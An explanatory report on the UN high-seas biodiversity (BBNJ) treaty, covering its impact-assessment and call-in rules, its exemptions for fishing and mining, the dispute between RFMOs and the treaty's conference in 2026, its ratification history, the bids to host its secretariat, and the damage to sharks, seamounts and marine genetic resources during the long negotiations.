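Delegates disagreed over whether the COP or the individual state should decide if an activity may go ahead. A government that expects jobs and taxes from a fish farm is a poor judge of the damage, especially damage far from its own coast. On the other hand, the law of the sea makes each state responsible for its own ships and companies. A conference that meets every year or two would also delay many harmless projects, and might reject some for political reasons.

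The conference left the decision with the state. In return, the states that had wanted the COP to decide obtained a "call-in mechanism", which lets other parties challenge a finding that a project needs no full assessment. A neighbouring government worried about the fish farm has 40 days from publication of the finding to register its concerns. Both the government in charge and the Scientific and Technical Body must consider them. The Body may also evaluate the likely effects and recommend that the government reconsider its finding.

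The government can reject the recommendation and approve the farm. But the concerns and the recommendation are public, so the government would have to defend its decision against a written scientific opinion. The scientific body can also send the government recommendations after the farm has opened if it believes the farm may be doing significant harm.

Scott and Liu doubt that this will stop many projects. They cite a 2010 review of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol, which requires international scrutiny of the most serious projects but also leaves the decision to the state. None of the first 19 such assessments appeared to have led to a project being substantially changed, let alone cancelled. This does not prove that the assessments had no effect, because a government that expects scrutiny may change or drop a harmful plan before submitting an assessment. It does suggest that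 outside comments rarely change a project once a government has publicly proposed it.

### What the treaty exempts or leaves to others

The treaty does not apply to warships, military aircraft or naval support ships, so a navy can hold a sonar exercise over a protected seamount without an impact assessment. Other non-commercial government ships must follow only the rules on genetic resources.

The treaty exempts fishing only from its rules on genetic resources, so in principle the duty to assess impacts could cover a new deep-sea fishery. But a party may skip both the screening and the assessment if it determines that another body has already required an equivalent assessment and that the results will be taken into account. It may also skip them if the activity complies with rules that another body designed to keep harm below the treaty's threshold. A government whose trawlers follow an RFMO's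 rules will probably claim this second exception, and again the government itself decides whether the conditions hold.

RFMOs continue to set catch limits, and the Seabed Authority continues to issue mining contracts. The treaty does not ban deep-sea mining or let the COP cancel a contract. A mining company's government can rely on the same exception if the Authority has already required an equivalent assessment.

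### Compliance and disputes

The Implementation and Compliance Committee will be the first body to deal with a party that ignores its duties. The COP elects its members from the parties' nominees. The committee helps parties carry out the treaty, and Article 55 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can examine why a government has published no assessments and recommend assistance, but it cannot impose a fine. In spring 2026 a group of countries asked that members stay out of deliberations about the party that nominated them, which would be a sensible protection for so small a body.

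The treaty's rules on disputes, which delegates borrowed from UNCLOS, provide a stronger remedy. If negotiation fails, one party can generally take another to an international court or tribunal, whose judgment binds both. States outside UNCLOS can choose among the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the International Court of Justice and arbitration. *The Agreement Under the U.N. Convention on the Law of the Sea* notes that the treaty follows the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement in letting parties refer technical disputes to a panel of experts.

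A neighbouring state could therefore sue the government that approved the fish farm without a proper assessment. This gives the duty to assess more force than the call-in mechanism alone would, although a case may take years and governments seldom sue each other over damage to waters that neither owns.

The treaty gives courts no jurisdiction over sovereignty or over whether an area lies within national jurisdiction. The COP can ask the Law of the Sea Tribunal for an advisory opinion on whether a proposal conforms with the treaty, but not on a matter within another body's competence. This makes it hard to obtain a ruling in advance on what the COP may do where an RFMO is already active.

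### How far the fishing states shaped the text

Scott and Liu find it surprising that a treaty on high-seas biodiversity contains no substantive provision that directly addresses fishing. They attribute the omission to the major distant-water fishing states, whose fleets work far from home. Fourteen countries accounted for 90 per cent of high-seas fishing as of 2018. China has the largest fleet. Its government reported 2,551 distant-water vessels in 2022, though outside estimates run as high as 17,000.

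Scott and Liu's evidence comes mainly from the negotiating record. China, Japan and South Korea repeatedly expressed concern about the treaty's effect on their use of fish stocks, and China and Japan tried to keep fish caught for food out of its explicit terms. The final text largely matches what they asked for. Scott and Liu then examine three ways the treaty could still reduce the damage from fishing: protected areas, impact assessments and cooperation between the COP and the RFMOs. They conclude that a fishing state could weaken or avoid each one, and that a large improvement is unlikely unless fishing states become determined to achieve it.

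The record fits this explanation but does not show that the fishing states were the only cause. Australia and New Zealand, which supported the treaty, also wanted in 2015 to protect existing bodies. The fishing states were also divided. The United States is on the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's list of major distant-water fishing nations, yet was among those that favoured including fisheries in 2016. The argument is strongest for China, Japan, South Korea and Russia. But even China did not get everything it wanted, since the treaty lets the COP create protected areas by vote even where other bodies exist.

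### The dispute of spring 2026

The conflict between the two readings of the non-undermining rule came up again when the Preparatory Commission drafted rules for the COP in March and April 2026. Mongabay reports that five RFMOs jointly proposed changes to the draft rules of procedure that would help secure their part in decisions under the treaty. The five included the commissions for southern bluefin tuna, Indian Ocean tuna, and the western and central Pacific.

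The Preparatory Commission's draft recognises that the RFMOs' mandates and the treaty's complement each other, but it does not adopt the RFMOs' own wording. It calls for strategies to "manage overlapping mandates and avoid duplication of efforts", where appropriate by using other bodies' expertise and existing arrangements, and repeats that the treaty should not undermine those bodies. The COP still has to vote on this text.

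Greenpeace's Megan Randles called the proposal a "completely unacceptable power-grab" on behalf of the fishing industry. Gabrielle Carmine, whose team had scored the RFMOs in 2025, said states had wanted the treaty precisely because the existing system was fragmented and inefficient. Some experts thought the draft deferred too much to the RFMOs and would give them significant power over the COP's scientific work and decisions on protected areas. Ryan Orgera of the advocacy group Accountability.Fish argued that RFMOs are not equipped to help create protected areas because they tend to treat each fishery separately.

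The heads of three of the five organisations rejected the criticism. Dominic Vallieres of the bluefin tuna commission said the proposal reflected only a wish for efficient collaboration. Paul de Bruyn of the Indian Ocean commission said the RFMOs did not want to restrict protected areas, only to be "duly consulted" and "part of the decision-making process". Rhea Moss-Christian of the Pacific commission added that many of her organisation's members had signed or joined the treaty.

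The case for working through the RFMOs is stronger than their critics suggest. An RFMO's closure binds all its members, including any that stay outside the treaty, and RFMOs already have catch data and some ability to monitor ships. A trawling ban adopted by the COP alone would lack these advantages, and the states whose fleets matter most might object to it. But RFMOs have long had the power to close seamounts, and several have seldom used it.

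The treaty already covers one of De Bruyn's two requests, because it requires the secretariat to consult RFMOs on every proposal that affects them. The other, a part in the decision, would be new. RFMOs are not parties and have no vote, and the draft rules do not give them one. Their main influence may come earlier, when the Scientific and Technical Body decides whose data and advice to rely on.

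Greenpeace also published an analysis of eight major RFMOs over five years, which found that industry representatives made up nearly a third of the average national delegation. All three RFMO heads questioned it, saying that NGOs have a large presence too and that the number of industry delegates does not measure their influence. The second point is correct, but the figure still supports Orgera's warning that a government's environment ministry may vote for a protected area at the COP while its fisheries ministry opposes the matching closure in an RFMO.

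### How much of the gap the treaty closes

The treaty does most for activities that had no regulator. Parties must now report bioprospecting and share its benefits, though nobody can refuse permission for a voyage. Any new industry, such as fish farming on the high seas, comes under a common impact assessment procedure from the start. The COP can also protect places where no regional body manages bottom fishing, at least from ships whose states have joined the treaty and do not object.

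For activities that already had a regulator, the treaty mostly adds procedure. The Conference of the Parties (COP) can now examine a seamount as a whole, collect the views of every body with a mandate there and publish a single plan for it. Assessments must consider the combined damage from different activities, which no one was previously responsible for checking. But parties need only "consider" making a strategic assessment of an entire programme of activities, such as a plan to open a new region to fish farms. And if the Seabed Authority licensed mining in an area closed to fishing on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, the COP could recommend that the Authority reconsider but could not overrule it.

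The treaty is weakest on fishing, which the Working Group had identified as the main threat. If states had given the COP full power over high-seas fisheries, it could have protected the seamount from trawlers by a three-quarters vote. But several of the states with the largest fleets would probably have refused to join such a treaty, leaving their trawlers outside its rules. As parties, they at least have to answer a recommendation from the COP, explain any objection and defend their assessments in public. Whether this protects the corals from trawling will depend on how the same governments vote in the RFMOs.

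## Ratification and the preparation of the first conference

The treaty's rules on bioprospecting, protected areas and impact assessments became binding 120 days after the 60th state ratified it. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, receives the ratifications and officially records them in the UN Treaty Collection's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*.

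### Why sixty

It is not clear why delegates settled on 60 ratifications, a little under a third of the UN's 193 members. UNCLOS had also needed 60, but the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement had needed only 30.

The choice of threshold affected the timing less than one might expect. The thirtieth state ratified on 4 June 2025, so a threshold of 30 would have brought the treaty into force only fifteen weeks earlier. A threshold of 100 would have delayed it by about a year. These figures are only a rough guide, because governments might have ratified at different times under another threshold.

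The 120-day wait gave the first parties time to prepare and let other states join before the treaty took effect. For a state that joins later, the treaty takes effect 30 days after that state's own deposit.

News accounts differ on which state was the sixtieth to ratify. UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) names Morocco, while IISD names Sierra Leone. Both states deposited their instruments on 19 September 2025. The confusion probably comes from the European Union, which is a party but does not count towards the 60, according to a note in *Global momentum carries High Seas Treaty to historic entry into force* by the animal welfare charity IFAW. With the EU included, the total that evening was 61.

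### From Palau to 108 parties

Palau, a Pacific island state, ratified first, on 22 January 2024. By the end of that year there were 15 ratifications, most of them by small island states. There were still only 22 on 27 May 2025, but two weeks later there were 51. The EU and six of its members deposited their instruments on 28 May, and 18 states did so on 9 June, when the UN Ocean Conference opened in Nice.

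Ten more states had joined by 19 September, according to the High Seas Alliance (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The treaty entered into force two years and four months after it opened for signature. IDDRI puts the average wait for recent environmental treaties at four years.

The treaty took effect in January 2026 with 83 parties, and ratifications continued. There were 88 parties by early April. The High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) dates the hundredth to 23 September, a total that again seems to include the EU. By late November there were 108 parties, but more than 80 UN members had still not joined.

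### What held governments up

The United Kingdom signed the treaty on 20 September 2023, the day it opened for signature, but needed a new law to ratify it. The law firm CMS reports that in June 2025 the government announced a bill for this purpose and promised to introduce it by the end of that year. The UK deposited its instrument of ratification on 10 July 2026, almost 34 months after signing.

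Germany signed on the same day and took even longer to ratify, until 22 September 2026. The conservation group OceanCare, quoted by the High Seas Alliance, praised it for adopting comprehensive national legislation early enough to carry out the treaty from its first day as a party. This is an advantage because a government without the legal power to make its universities and companies follow the treaty's rules could break the treaty as soon as it joined. But a state that delays joining so it can prepare thoroughly has no vote in the meantime.

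In many governments, the foreign ministry also had to share the work of preparing the ratification, because research vessels, fishing and patents each fall under a different ministry. The UK held a general election in July 2024 and Germany held one in February 2025, in both cases between signing and ratifying. The elections probably caused some delay, but it is hard to say how much.

Most of the delay in Nigeria's ratification came before the president signed it. Nigeria signed the treaty in May 2024, and allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* reports that President Bola Tinubu signed the instrument of ratification on 20 October 2026. Nigeria's ambassador deposited it in New York five weeks later.

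EU members faced a further complication because they share some of the relevant powers with the Union. The EU told the depositary that it alone is responsible for conserving marine life under the common fisheries policy, while it shares responsibility for environmental policy with its members. Neither the EU nor its members could carry out the whole treaty alone, so both had to join.

The time between signature and ratification can understate how long a country took to prepare, however. Barbados, Guinea-Bissau and Jordan each ratified on the day they signed, presumably because they had done the domestic work beforehand.

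### What sped them up

Deposits cluster around deadlines and public events. Eighteen states deposited their instruments on the first day at Nice, and another 13 did so between 20 and 26 September 2025, around the annual gathering of world leaders at the UN General Assembly. It is very unlikely that 18 governments finished their domestic procedures on the same day, so some had probably been holding back instruments that were ready. For those states, Nice affected when they deposited more than whether they joined. For others, a promise to ratify by the conference may have given ministers a reason to push a bill through parliament.

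The starting date had a similar effect. A state had to deposit its instrument by 18 December 2025 for the treaty to bind it from 17 January 2026. Japan, China, Brazil and Iceland all did so between 12 and 17 December.

Between these dates, campaigners kept pressing governments to ratify. The High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker* followed each country's progress in what the group called a "race for ratification". Governments had their own campaign, the High Ambition Coalition, in which the EU leads more than 40 countries. 1848's *Global ocean conservation treaty enters into force*, a repost of an EU statement, says the coalition was instrumental in speeding up ratification, but the EU is not a neutral judge of its own work.

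The EU also offered a €40 million programme, including €10 million for technical assistance on request, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes High Seas Treaty entering into force as conservation milestone*. The programme was launched at Nice, so it can't explain much of the surge there, though the prospect of help may have encouraged some governments. It is more likely to have helped developing countries that joined later.

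### Where the major states stand

Five states still doubted the need for a treaty in January 2015. Canada, Japan and South Korea have since joined it, but Russia and the United States have not. The table combines the UN's record with the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, a government record with more recent dates.

| State | Signed | Ratified or acceded | Treaty binding from |
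|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 31 October 2023 | 19 March 2025 | 17 January 2026 |
| Japan | Did not sign | 12 December 2025 | 17 January 2026 |
| China | 20 September 2023 | 15 December 2025 | 17 January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 20 September 2023 | 10 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 |
| Canada | 4 March 2024 | 23 September 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| United States | 20 September 2023 | No | Not bound |
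| Russia | No | No | Not bound |

Japan, South Korea and Canada obtained changes to the text and later accepted it. This supports the view that consensus widened participation in the treaty, at least in their case, but does not prove that they would have stayed out if the majority had outvoted them.

When they joined the treaty, China, Japan, the UK, Canada and the EU protected their interests by using the exception for genetic material collected before it bound them. Much of the material already in the world's leading laboratories will therefore stay outside the duty to share benefits.

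China also declared that the treaty must not undermine the "competence or operation" of existing bodies, the stricter reading it had defended during the talks. It added that protected areas may not include any area where a state claims sovereignty or jurisdiction. This could matter in the South China Sea, where several governments' claims overlap. The UK and Australia declared that the Antarctic Treaty system already provides a comprehensive framework for Antarctica, which suggests they would not welcome a competing protected area there. Other governments can see from such declarations how a party will argue, but the declarations cannot change that party's legal duties.

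### What the absence of the United States and Russia costs

An American laboratory can collect sponges from the seamount without notifying anyone under the treaty, and it owes nothing to the benefit-sharing system. A Russian trawler can ignore a protected area there unless a fisheries organisation that Russia belongs to has also closed it. Russia belongs to several such organisations but has no duty to promote the treaty's goals in them.

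Seabed mining is another example. Global Times' *China’s Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat*, an article in Chinese state media, reports that the United States simplified its own permit procedure in January 2026. A US subsidiary of a Canadian company then applied for rights to about 65,000 square kilometres of international seabed between Hawaii and Mexico. The United States has no duty to assess the project under the treaty's rules. As a signatory, it must refrain from defeating the treaty's object and purpose. Russia, which has not signed, has no such obligation.

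The treaty also has less funding, because the United States would probably have owed the largest contribution. Both countries may attend the COP as observers but lose influence because they cannot vote or nominate experts to its committees. One benefit for supporters of protected areas is that neither government can vote against a proposal or formally object to it.

### In force but not in operation

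The treaty became binding on its parties on 17 January 2026, but it had no permanent secretariat, scientific body or budget. The UN's law of the sea division was doing the secretariat's early work, partly with EU money.

The General Assembly had set up the Preparatory Commission in April 2024 to prepare the institutions. After an organisational meeting that June, it held two-week sessions in April 2025, August 2025 and March to April 2026. The South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, found that the August session had made progress on drafts but only partly settled the core issues. At that session, developing countries insisted that the new arrangements be practical, fair and well funded.

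At the start of the last session, the co-chairs, from Belize and Australia, asked delegates for clean texts. They warned that there was no reason to think unresolved disputes would "somehow be easier to resolve" at the COP. The draft rules of procedure that delegates sent to the COP still had square brackets around wording that states had not agreed on.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegations argued at length over how much support later changes to the rules should need. Some wanted to require consensus, while others supported a two-thirds or simple majority. The draft requires a three-quarters majority if consensus fails, and India and Saudi Arabia reserved their positions on it. With 100 parties voting, 26 could block a change under the draft, compared with 34 under a two-thirds rule.

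Delegates also disagreed about how to count the EU's votes. The EU can vote on behalf of its member states that have joined the treaty, and Egypt and Türkiye wanted the rule to mention members "present and voting". If this meant that only member states in the room counted, the EU might lose votes when some were absent. Iceland, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Norway replied that the treaty had already settled the question and that nobody should renegotiate it.

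Another dispute was over which observers could attend the meetings. Under one proposal, a single party's objection could have kept out a campaign group or scientific organisation. As a compromise, Singapore suggested that the COP make the final decision as a procedural matter, by simple majority if necessary. Seventeen landlocked developing countries still wanted a guaranteed seat on the bureau, the group of officers that helps run the COP.

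Russia could speak at the session but could not take part in the decisions, which by then only signatories and parties could make. Its delegate said that if Russia had been able to take part, it would have dissociated itself from the consensus because the documents made an unbalanced treaty worse.

### The contest for the secretariat

Belgium offered to host the secretariat in Brussels, Chile in Valparaíso and China in Xiamen. The secretariat has no vote, but governments care about its independence because it will manage the information platform and handle proposals for protected areas. China's candidacy is a notable change from 2015, when it opposed a timetable for the talks and binding mechanisms in the treaty.

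On 6 November 2026 Belgium and Chile merged their bids to host the treaty's secretariat. ABC Color's *Bélgica y Chile aúnan sus candidaturas para la sede del Tratado* (2026) reports that Valparaíso would get the headquarters and main functions, including management of the financial mechanism. Brussels would host the information platform's technical infrastructure and the treaty's committee meetings. The EJIL: Talk! blog post *One Secretariat, Two Continents* (2026) notes that the merger came only nine weeks before the COP. The two governments say they want to make a decision easier. The merger may also keep them from splitting the votes of states that do not want the secretariat in China.

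China's offer includes a 15-storey building and two support buildings, free of charge and for the long term. allAfrica's *Accord sur la «Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction»* adds that China would give $3 million to the voluntary trust fund, more than four times what the fund held in April. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the joint bid problematic under the treaty and unfair to its competitor. He also said that the United States had no say in the choice because it was a party to neither the treaty nor UNCLOS.

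China Economic Net's *Splitting the BBNJ Secretariat falls short of the treaty’s own tests* (2026) argues against dividing the work between two cities. Chinese state media have a stake in the result, but the practical concern is reasonable, because the secretariat will have to manage a platform whose equipment is on another continent. But many organisations run computer systems remotely, and the COP could still decline the Belgian part of the offer.

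If the parties cannot agree on a seat, they will hold a secret ballot that requires a two-thirds majority. If 105 parties vote, the winner will need 70 votes. Even with only two bids left, both might fall short of 70 at first.

### The first conference and the earliest protected area

The treaty requires the first Conference of the Parties to meet within a year of entry into force. The Preparatory Commission's co-chairs recommended 11 to 22 January 2027 at UN headquarters in New York, which would open the meeting six days before the deadline. The conference must decide on its rules of procedure, budget, secretariat and committees before it can take up most other business.

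States that want to vote from the first day have to deposit their instruments by 12 December 2026. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* counted 22 African parties out of 104 in late October. Voting together, they would fall just short of the quarter needed to block decisions that require a three-quarters majority, such as those on sharing profits from genetic resources. Another 32 African states had not joined, so a few more ratifications could give African parties enough votes to block such decisions.

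Governments can already prepare proposals for protected areas. The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty* lists possible sites, including the Sargasso Sea in the Atlantic, the Nazca and Salas y Gómez ridges off South America, and the Emperor Seamounts in the North Pacific. But the first COP cannot approve any of them, because the Scientific and Technical Body must assess every proposal and will not exist until the COP elects its members.

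The second COP is therefore the earliest that could approve a protected area. The draft rules provide for annual meetings at first, so the second would be held around January 2028. A protected area approved then would become binding around May, after the 120-day period for objections. Even this schedule assumes that the new body can finish its first assessments, with a public consultation in between, in about twelve months.

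The first protected area could easily be delayed, because the Preparatory Commission did not settle whether the first COP may elect the members of the scientific body. If the election is left to the second COP, the first protected area will probably have to wait until the third, around 2029. Governments have promised to protect 30 per cent of the ocean by 2030, and only about 1 per cent of the high seas is protected now.

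## What happened on the high seas while states negotiated

Between the General Assembly's decision of November 2004 and the treaty's entry into force in January 2026, ships kept fishing the high seas, companies kept patenting marine genes and mining firms kept surveying the seabed. An estimate of the harm caused by the delay has to exclude damage done before 2004 and damage the treaty would not have stopped even if states had finished it in 2010. For oceanic sharks, the best-documented case, the delay accounts for a fairly small part of a very large loss.

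### Fishing effort

There is no reliable record of high-seas fishing effort going back to 2004. Global Fishing Watch maps fishing using position signals that larger vessels broadcast and satellites pick up, but its maps begin in 2012. Researchers using such data observed more than 40 million hours of fishing worldwide in 2016. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that the fleets of China, Spain, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea did 85 per cent of the high-seas fishing the researchers observed.

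Greenpeace UK calculated that high-seas fishing rose by 8.5 per cent between 2018 and 2022, to nearly 8.5 million hours a year. Drifting longlines, which carry baited hooks through open water and also catch many unwanted animals, made up over three-quarters of those hours. The increase may not be real, because Global Fishing Watch attributes a large jump in its 2022 data to better signal reception, especially in the crowded waters of East and Southeast Asia. Those waters are mostly coastal, but even a small improvement in reception farther out could produce a rise of 8.5 per cent.

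### Sharks and rays

Animal populations are a better guide to what happened on the high seas than hours of fishing. Pacoureau, Rigby and colleagues (2021), in *Half a century of global decline in oceanic sharks and rays*, used 57 records of abundance for 18 species to model how each population had changed since 1970. They combined the yearly changes by species and region into a global index, which had fallen by 71 per cent by 2018, with a 95 per cent range of 63 to 78. They also assessed extinction risk for all 31 species of oceanic sharks and rays, and found that 24 were threatened in 2018, compared with nine in 1980 by a retrospective estimate.

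The evidence that fishing caused this is strong. Fishing is the main threat in all 31 extinction-risk assessments, and six of the eight species with a formal stock assessment were below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Pacoureau and colleagues also report an 18-fold rise in "relative fishing pressure", the ratio of the catch to the number of sharks left. This ratio rises when crews catch more sharks or when fewer sharks remain, so the increase does not mean 18 times as much fishing. The catch itself roughly tripled.

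Most of the decline in oceanic sharks and rays came before the talks. Pacoureau and colleagues describe the global decline as steady. If it was, about four-fifths of the fall since 1970 had happened by 2004, when the General Assembly set up its Working Group. The populations that remained then declined by roughly a quarter up to 2018. The decline varied widely by region. Atlantic populations began to stabilise at a low level after 2000, while those in the Indian Ocean ended up 85 per cent below their 1970 level. Devil rays in the south-west Indian Ocean declined by at least 85 per cent in 15 years, nearly all of them years when the talks were under way.

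An earlier treaty would probably not have saved many of these animals. The four main tuna RFMOs already had power over the fleets that caught them. They banned crews from keeping some vulnerable species of little commercial value, but their limits for the more valuable sharks were mostly weaker than scientists advised. Under the treaty as adopted, the COP could only have recommended that the RFMOs take stronger measures.

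A treaty with power over catches might have achieved more, since strict rules have worked elsewhere. White sharks are recovering in several regions, helped by bans on keeping them, and hammerheads are increasing in the north-west Atlantic under quotas that the United States enforces strictly. But oceanic sharks also swim through national waters, where a high-seas treaty could not have limited the catch.

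### Patents on marine genes

Patents are hard to track over time because each research team has counted them differently. An early count found 677 international claims from 1991 to 2009 involving genes from 520 marine species, according to *Deep-Sea Species in the Patent System*.

The best-known count of marine gene sequences in patents dates from 2018, when Robert Blasiak and colleagues built a database of them. They took the species and the registering party from each record and included only international applications, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Racing to claim the biodiversity of the seas* (2018). They found 12,998 sequences from 862 species. The German chemical company BASF had registered 47 per cent of the sequences, according to University of British Columbia's *One company owns half the patents for genes from marine species*, and the 30 largest owners held 84 per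 cent of the patents.

In response, BASF told The Independent that most of its sequences came from public databases and that nobody can patent a sequence that is already public. It said its applications largely covered uses it had developed itself, such as raising crop yields. This is a fair objection to the headline, because a sequence listed in an application does not necessarily belong to the applicant, but it doesn't change how few companies are involved.

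In a 2024 update, *Growing prominence of deep-sea life in marine bioprospecting*, Zhivkoplias, Jouffray and colleagues added applications to national patent offices. Only 37 per cent of the records named a species, so they compared the unlabelled sequences with known proteins to find those that probably came from the sea. They identified 4,779 patent filings from 1989 to 2022, with genes from 1,639 species. Three companies, BASF, IFF and DuPont, had used sequences from 949 of these species. Among the 100 largest applicants, those based in the United States, Germany and Japan had made 78 per cent of the filings.

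The rise from 520 species to 862 and then 1,639 cannot serve as a growth rate, because the totals are cumulative and the last team searched far more records than the others. *Use of genetic resources and biotechnology*, a chapter by Blasiak, Rabone and colleagues in the UN's latest ocean assessment, repeats the 2024 figures. Blasiak also worked on the 2024 count, so the chapter does not confirm it independently.

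It is also unclear how many of these genes came from the high seas. Zhivkoplias and colleagues found that 281 of the 1,639 species had been recorded beyond national jurisdiction, and only five lived nowhere else. The true number is probably higher, because most marine species in the patents are microbes and the database of species records listed only 499 species of bacteria and seven of archaea, another group of microbes. A company could also have collected a widespread species in coastal waters. Blasiak and colleagues count 15 to 20 approved drugs of marine origin, and at least two of these come from a Caribbean sponge.

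Patenting marine genetic sequences probably did little damage to marine life. The ten largest patent holders do no marine research themselves and take their sequences from public databases. But developing countries may have lost a share of the proceeds, and the delay in reaching a treaty has a lasting effect on that share. A government that joins the treaty can exclude material collected before the treaty bound it, as Japan, China and the EU have done, so each year of talks added to the material that could be excluded.

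### Seabed mining

The Seabed Authority had seven exploration contracts in 2004, 17 by 2013 and about 30 by the mid-2020s. Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) reported in November 2026 that no commercial deep-sea mining had begun anywhere in the world. The leases in the title are in US waters off American Samoa, which the treaty does not cover. The Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining by January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026).

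On 21 January 2026, four days after the BBNJ Agreement took effect, the United States made it easier to apply for mining rights beyond national jurisdiction. Because the United States is not a party to UNCLOS, its ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, issues licences to American companies under a 1980 law. NOAA's old regulations required a company to hold an exploration licence before it could apply for a commercial mining permit. The new rule, set out in NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), lets a company apply for both at once.

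The rule covers nodules, the metal-rich lumps on or just below the seabed surface, but not the crusts that grow on seamounts. NOAA argued that the 1980 law had never required two separate steps, and that decades of surveys had made the first less necessary. Of the 1,736 individual written submissions it received, 1,477 opposed the rule or seabed mining in general.

The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, was the first company to use the procedure. It applied for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, up from 25,000 in its April 2025 application, according to Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision by mid-December 2026.

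That decision will not yet allow mining. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that NOAA will decide only whether to certify the application, and that certification would lead to an environmental impact statement and another round of public comments. NOAA has already certified a separate exploration application from the same company. Two conservation groups sued over it on 30 September. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, says in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that the agency gave the public none of the relevant documents to review. The court has not yet ruled on that claim.

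Surveys disturb the seabed much less than mining would, so the slow pace of the treaty talks has probably done little harm to the nodule fields so far. An earlier treaty would not have bound the United States unless it had joined. States also chose to leave mining to the Seabed Authority, so the Authority's unfinished rules matter more for the nodule fields than the date of the BBNJ Agreement.

### Harm that a treaty could have prevented

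Warming, acidification and oxygen loss, which Blasiak and colleagues list among the main pressures on marine life, also did damage during these years. All three result mostly from greenhouse gas emissions, which governments negotiate under other treaties. A protected area can spare a coral reef the added stress of trawling, but it can't stop the water from warming.

An earlier treaty could have done most for seamounts in the roughly one-quarter of the high seas where no regional body could restrict bottom fishing. The COP itself could have banned the parties' ships from trawling there. Cold-water corals grow so slowly that a reef broken in 2010 will not recover within a human lifetime. This damage may be the most serious harm from the delay, but nobody has measured it, because few of these seamounts had been surveyed before trawlers reached them. The delay also clearly postponed notice of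 bioprospecting and payments to developing countries.

### Resolution 61/105 on bottom fishing

States acted on bottom trawling on the high seas before the treaty was ready. In 2004 many marine scientists and campaign groups wanted the General Assembly to halt the practice, but that November the Assembly only asked states to consider temporary bans case by case. On 8 December 2006 it adopted resolution 61/105, which went much further.

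The resolution called on RFMOs to assess whether each bottom fishery would significantly harm vulnerable ecosystems, such as coral reefs and sponge beds, and to prevent the harm or refuse to authorise the fishing. It also asked them to close areas where these ecosystems occurred or were likely to occur. The deadline for these measures was 31 December 2008. Where no RFMO existed, the resolution asked flag states to do the same for their own ships.

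The resolution was not binding, so its request became law only where an RFMO or a government turned it into a rule. Several RFMOs closed seamounts and adopted the encounter rule. Others were slow, and the Assembly acknowledged in 2009 that states had not fully carried out the resolution. Two RFMOs still had no closures in mid-2018. The resolution seems to have kept trawlers off some reefs, but its effect depended on the RFMOs, whose record had prompted it.

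### Protected areas in the Atlantic and the Southern Ocean

The members of the OSPAR Convention created the first network of protected areas on the high seas. In 2008 they approved the largest site, on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, in principle. In September 2010 they adopted six areas that together cover about 286,000 square kilometres, and the decisions took effect in April 2011. The members at first left out the northern part of the largest site because of Iceland's claim to an extended continental shelf, then in 2012 protected only the water there.

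These areas bind OSPAR's fifteen governments and the European Union. They show that a willing group of states can protect part of the high seas within about three years, but there is little sign that the areas changed conditions in the water. OSPAR cannot restrict fishing, and the fisheries commission had separately banned bottom trawling over much of the ridge in 2009.

The commission that manages marine life around Antarctica can restrict fishing, which makes its protected areas stronger and more contested. Its members agreed on their first area, near the South Orkney Islands, in 2009. New Zealand and the United States proposed a far larger one in the Ross Sea in 2012. China and Russia held it up for several years, and members reached consensus only in October 2016. The area took effect in December 2017 and covers 1.55 million square kilometres, with fishing banned in about 70 per cent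 of it. To win agreement, its supporters accepted that it would expire after 35 years unless members renewed it.

The Ross Sea rules bind all members of the commission, including China, Russia and the United States. They keep toothfish boats out of a large area, but fishing continues outside it, so some boats may have moved there. Toothfish live for decades, and it is too early to tell whether their numbers have changed. By 2024 the members had not approved any of the other large areas some of them had proposed for the Southern Ocean.

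### The central Arctic Ocean

For most of history, ice kept fishing boats out of the high seas around the North Pole. As the summer ice shrank, governments saw that fleets might arrive before anyone knew what fish lived there. The US Congress called for an international agreement in 2008. The five states with coasts on the central Arctic Ocean promised in July 2015 to keep their own fishing boats out, and that December they opened talks with China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

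The ten parties finished the text in November 2017, signed it in October 2018 and brought it into force on 25 June 2021. The agreement covers about 2.8 million square kilometres. No party may let its ships fish there commercially until the parties have studied the ecosystem and agreed on rules for managing the catch. The ban lasts 16 years at first and then renews every five years unless a party objects.

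No commercial fishing has taken place in the area, but none had taken place before the agreement either, and ice still covers much of the water. The agreement has not yet had to stop a fleet that wanted to go there. It covers most of the states able to send one, including Russia and the United States, which are outside the BBNJ Agreement.

| Measure | Start of formal process | Took effect | Who must comply |
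|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 61/105 | 2004 | Adopted 2006, deadline end of 2008 | Nobody directly, RFMO members once their body acts |
| OSPAR areas | 2008 | 2011 | 15 governments and the EU |
| Ross Sea area | 2012 | 2017 | All members of the Antarctic commission |
| Central Arctic agreement | 2015 | 2021 | Nine states and the EU |
| BBNJ Agreement | 2004 | 2026 | 83 parties at the start |

### What the partial measures did for the treaty

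Each partial measure took three to six years from the start of its formal process, compared with more than twenty-one for the treaty. These measures were quicker partly because they involved fewer states or asked less of them. The central Arctic talks went fast because no country had a fleet fishing there. In the Ross Sea, where boats were already fishing, a smaller group still took more than four years to agree.

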